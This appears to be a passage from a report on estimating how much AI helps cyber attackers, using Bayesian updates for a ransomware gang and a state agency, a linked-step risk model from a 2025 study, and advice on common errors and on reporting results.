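Here *p* is the starting chance that finds tripled, *T* is the chance of a quiet record if they did, and *N* is the chance of a quiet record if they didn't.

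The agency's 0.6 comes from two further guesses. The first is an even chance that the agency uses its extra flaws within the year, and the second is a 70% chance that the record shows a surge if it does. If it holds them back, the chance of a surge is the same 10% as if it had found nothing extra. The total chance of a surge is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for a quiet record. A critic can then dispute the guess about stockpiling separately from the guess about detection.

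A surge would have raised the chance of tripling to 90% for the gang and 80% for the agency. But if defenders' AI were pushing attackers to use up old exploits, surges would be more common even without new finds. If the chance of a surge without new finds were 30% instead of 10%, a surge would raise the agency's figure only to 63%.

### Which assumption carries the result

The evaluator can now change one input at a time.

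| Changed assumption | Gang | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| Starting chance of tripling is 20% | 3% | 14% |
| Starting chance of tripling is 80% | 31% | 73% |
| Extra attacks are half as likely to show up as a surge | 38% | 46% |
| The attacker certainly uses the extra flaws this year | 10% | 25% |
| The attacker certainly keeps them | 50% | 50% |

The estimate for the gang depends heavily on the chance of detection, while the estimate for the agency depends mostly on the starting probability, because a year without detected attacks changes that probability little. If an attacker keeps everything it finds, the record doesn't change the estimate.

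The 10% estimate for the gang also depends on the assumption that a gang with more software flaws to exploit would carry out more attacks. Murphy and Stone (2025) give a reason to think so in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, where they argue that a shortage of skilled people and the cost of developing exploits hold criminals back today, while vulnerable targets are plentiful. For example, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If AI replaces some of the scarce labour, attacks should rise visibly.

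Some experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted were less sure, pointing out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit group, for instance, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. More attacks also attract more police attention. If there were a 30% chance that such limits would stop the gang from using its extra flaws, the chance of a quiet record after a tripling would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34. The chance that finds tripled would then be 27% instead of 10%.

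Additional quiet years add less evidence than one might expect, because an agency that is saving its exploits for a war will probably be quiet in all of them. If there is an even chance that the agency is doing this, the chance that it has tripled its finds is 33% after five quiet years, and will never fall below a third however long the silence lasts. An evaluator who treated the five years as separate pieces of evidence would put the chance at 12%.

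The record also does little to rule out gains larger than a tripling. Suppose a tenfold increase is possible too, and that no change, a tripling and a tenfold increase start out equally likely. If the agency used ten times as many flaws, the chance of a surge would be, say, 95%. After a quiet year, no change has a probability of 46%, a tripling 30% and a tenfold increase 24%. The record barely distinguishes a tripling from a tenfold increase because, in both cases, the most likely explanation for the quiet year is that the agency left its flaws unused.

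### Adding the other evidence

Other sources enter the estimate in the same way. For each, the evaluator estimates how many times as likely the evidence would be if finds had tripled as if they hadn't.

| Evidence about the agency | Times as likely if finds tripled | Chance of tripling so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 50% |
| No surge in attacks | 0.67 | 40% |
| AI models can find a growing share of the zero-days such agencies get caught using | 2 | 57% |
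| An AI company catches the agency's staff looking for flaws with its model | 1.5 | 67% |
| Phone exploits become more expensive | 1 | 67% |

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. It starts from even odds, which equal 1, and 1 × 0.67 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

The evaluator allows for each source's bias in the middle column. The company's logs get only 1.5 because an agency would probably try AI even if it helped little. The price rise gets 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged, because phones becoming harder to hack could explain it as well as a gain for attackers could.

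Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether finds tripled. Often they aren't, because one security company may supply the attack count, the attribution and the report on AI misuse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to combine mixed evidence about AI and cyber attacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a point and arrows show which quantities depend on which. If two reports rely on the same logs, arrows run from the logs to both, and the second report adds little to the first. The network also makes it easy to update the estimate when new evidence arrives. But somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and if these are invented, the estimate is no better founded than one from a simpler calculation with invented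 numbers.

### A risk model built from linked steps

To estimate harm, an evaluator needs to account for more steps, from the number of attackers to the damage they cause. The most detailed public attempt is a December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues.

Each of its nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. At one end, an amateur uses phishing to redirect invoice payments. At the other, a leading state's cyber unit steals missile and aircraft designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself. The rest cover extortion with stolen data, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

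For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first used public data to estimate the risk without useful AI, and an expert reviewed the result. To estimate how AI changes that risk, they used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay for bug reports. They asked questions of the form "If attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to this difficulty, how likely would they be to succeed at this step?" Nine human experts answered for ransomware against small firms, discussed their reasons and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

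Claude also produced estimates for small-firm ransomware, which show how the links combine. The first two rows of the table give the most likely value of each factor. The chance of success is the product of the most likely values for nine steps. The cost is a likely recovery cost plus a likely ransom, with the ransom scaled down because most victims don't pay.

| | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
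|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| All four multiplied | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

With late-2025 AI, no factor doubles, but the total is about 2.5 times the baseline. Most of the increase comes from a higher chance of success, because most of the nine steps become a little easier.

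The totals are rough because they multiply most likely values, which Murray and colleagues warn against when the estimates are skewed. Their simulation instead draws each factor from its full range. For late 2025, its most likely chance of success is 1.6%, far below the 11% in the table. Its most likely value for total harm is $103 million a year, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. Their baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so comparing it with the $103 million would wrongly suggest that AI had added nothing.

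In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected harm, with the largest increase for phishing. The expected harm rose further with AI that could solve every benchmark task. Current models are much stronger than those of late 2025, so these higher estimates probably describe the present better.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so the fall is partly an artefact and is weak evidence that AI made spies less effective. Where both humans and Claude gave estimates, the human estimates of uplift were much higher, in some cases more than ten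 times as high.

Another weakness is that neither benchmark tests social engineering, yet experts had to use Cybench scores to judge how well AI would help a gang negotiate a ransom. The model also leaves out how defenders would respond.

In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project for a wider audience, a critic argued that asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate. The model treats its factors as independent, but criminals attack more when attacks pay well, and companies spend more on defence when losses grow. The team acknowledged this but replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering one broad question may have different scenarios in mind. The critic's objection is especially serious for hidden attacks, because how attackers and defenders respond to each other largely determines which attacks anyone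 sees.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that victims can report only the attacks they detect, and try to compensate with wide ranges and expert review. None of the model's four factors is the probability of detection, and an attacker's skill at avoiding detection affects the estimate only through the chance that an attack succeeds. This omission is tolerable for ransomware, because the attacker has to contact the victim, but it is a bigger problem for espionage. If defenders notice one operation in ten, a baseline built from known operations will be ten times too low, and so will the estimate of harm, even if the uplift factor is right. The model also leaves out exploits that an agency holds in reserve.

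If the model included a detection probability, it could predict how many attacks should appear on public lists, and an evaluator could compare that prediction with the lists.

### Common errors

Each of these mistakes would noticeably change the agency's 67% in the worked example.

| Error | How it shows | The 67% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one source twice | Several reports trace back to the same logs or incident | 82% |
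| Treating capability as use | The estimate rises whenever a better model comes out, with no new evidence about attackers | 80% |
| Treating a floor as an average | A number that began as "at least" appears later without those words | 60% |
| Mixing actors | A detection rate from one kind of attacker appears in a calculation about another | 25% |

The 82% comes from counting the AI company's report three times, once directly and twice through news articles about it. The 80% comes from doubling the odds because a new model did well in a test, although test results had already helped set the starting chance. Inferring attacks directly from tests is also a problem because, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, tests of offence alone leave out what defenders gain from AI.

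Someone who treats recorded attacks as all attacks assumes that defenders would certainly have noticed a surge, and this assumption gives the 60%. Anterola and colleagues avoid the same mistake with money by treating the losses reported to the FBI as a lower bound. Using those losses as an estimate of worldwide harm would give about a thirtieth of the global figure.

The largest error here comes from using one attacker's number for another. The 25% comes from applying the gang's 0.1 to the agency, which would be right only if spies used every flaw at once and defenders nearly always noticed. An evaluator can avoid this by labeling every number with the attacker it describes.

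### Reporting the result

A report should let readers replace an assumption they disagree with and work out the new answer. The worked example might look like this:

| | Extortion gang | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did AI triple the exploitable flaws it found this year? | The same |
| Compared with | The same gang using the best tools without AI | The same agency using the best tools without AI |
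| Starting chance | 50% | 50% |
| Evidence | Quiet year | Quiet year, tests on old zero-days, AI company's logs, prices |
| Result | 10% | 67% |
| Range when one assumption changes | 3% to 38% | 33% to 89% |
| Most important assumption | Defenders would notice the extra attacks | The starting chance |
| What would change the result | Signs that the gang is holding exploits back | A surge next year (83%) or another quiet year (63%) |

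The ranges come from changing the starting chance to 20% or 80% and from halving the chance that extra attacks show up as a surge. They aren't confidence intervals, and several assumptions could be wrong at once. The last row is worth working out before the evidence arrives, because it commits the evaluator to a response. The row also shows that a surge would change the agency's result about four times as much as another quiet year would.

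Readers also need to know what kind of evidence supports each entry. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023), a study of attacks on satellite systems, records whether each detail was reported by a source, inferred by the researchers, or unknown, and the same labels would be useful here. In the agency's case, the misuse of the AI model is reported, any shift towards flaws that AI can find is inferred, and the number of exploits in reserve is unknown.

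When sources disagreed, the satellite researchers noted the conflict and used the most conservative reading that the evidence supported. For uplift, it isn't clear which reading is conservative. A historian would hesitate to count an attack that may not have happened, while an official deciding whether to release a model would hesitate to leave it out. Calculating the result both ways and reporting both is safer.
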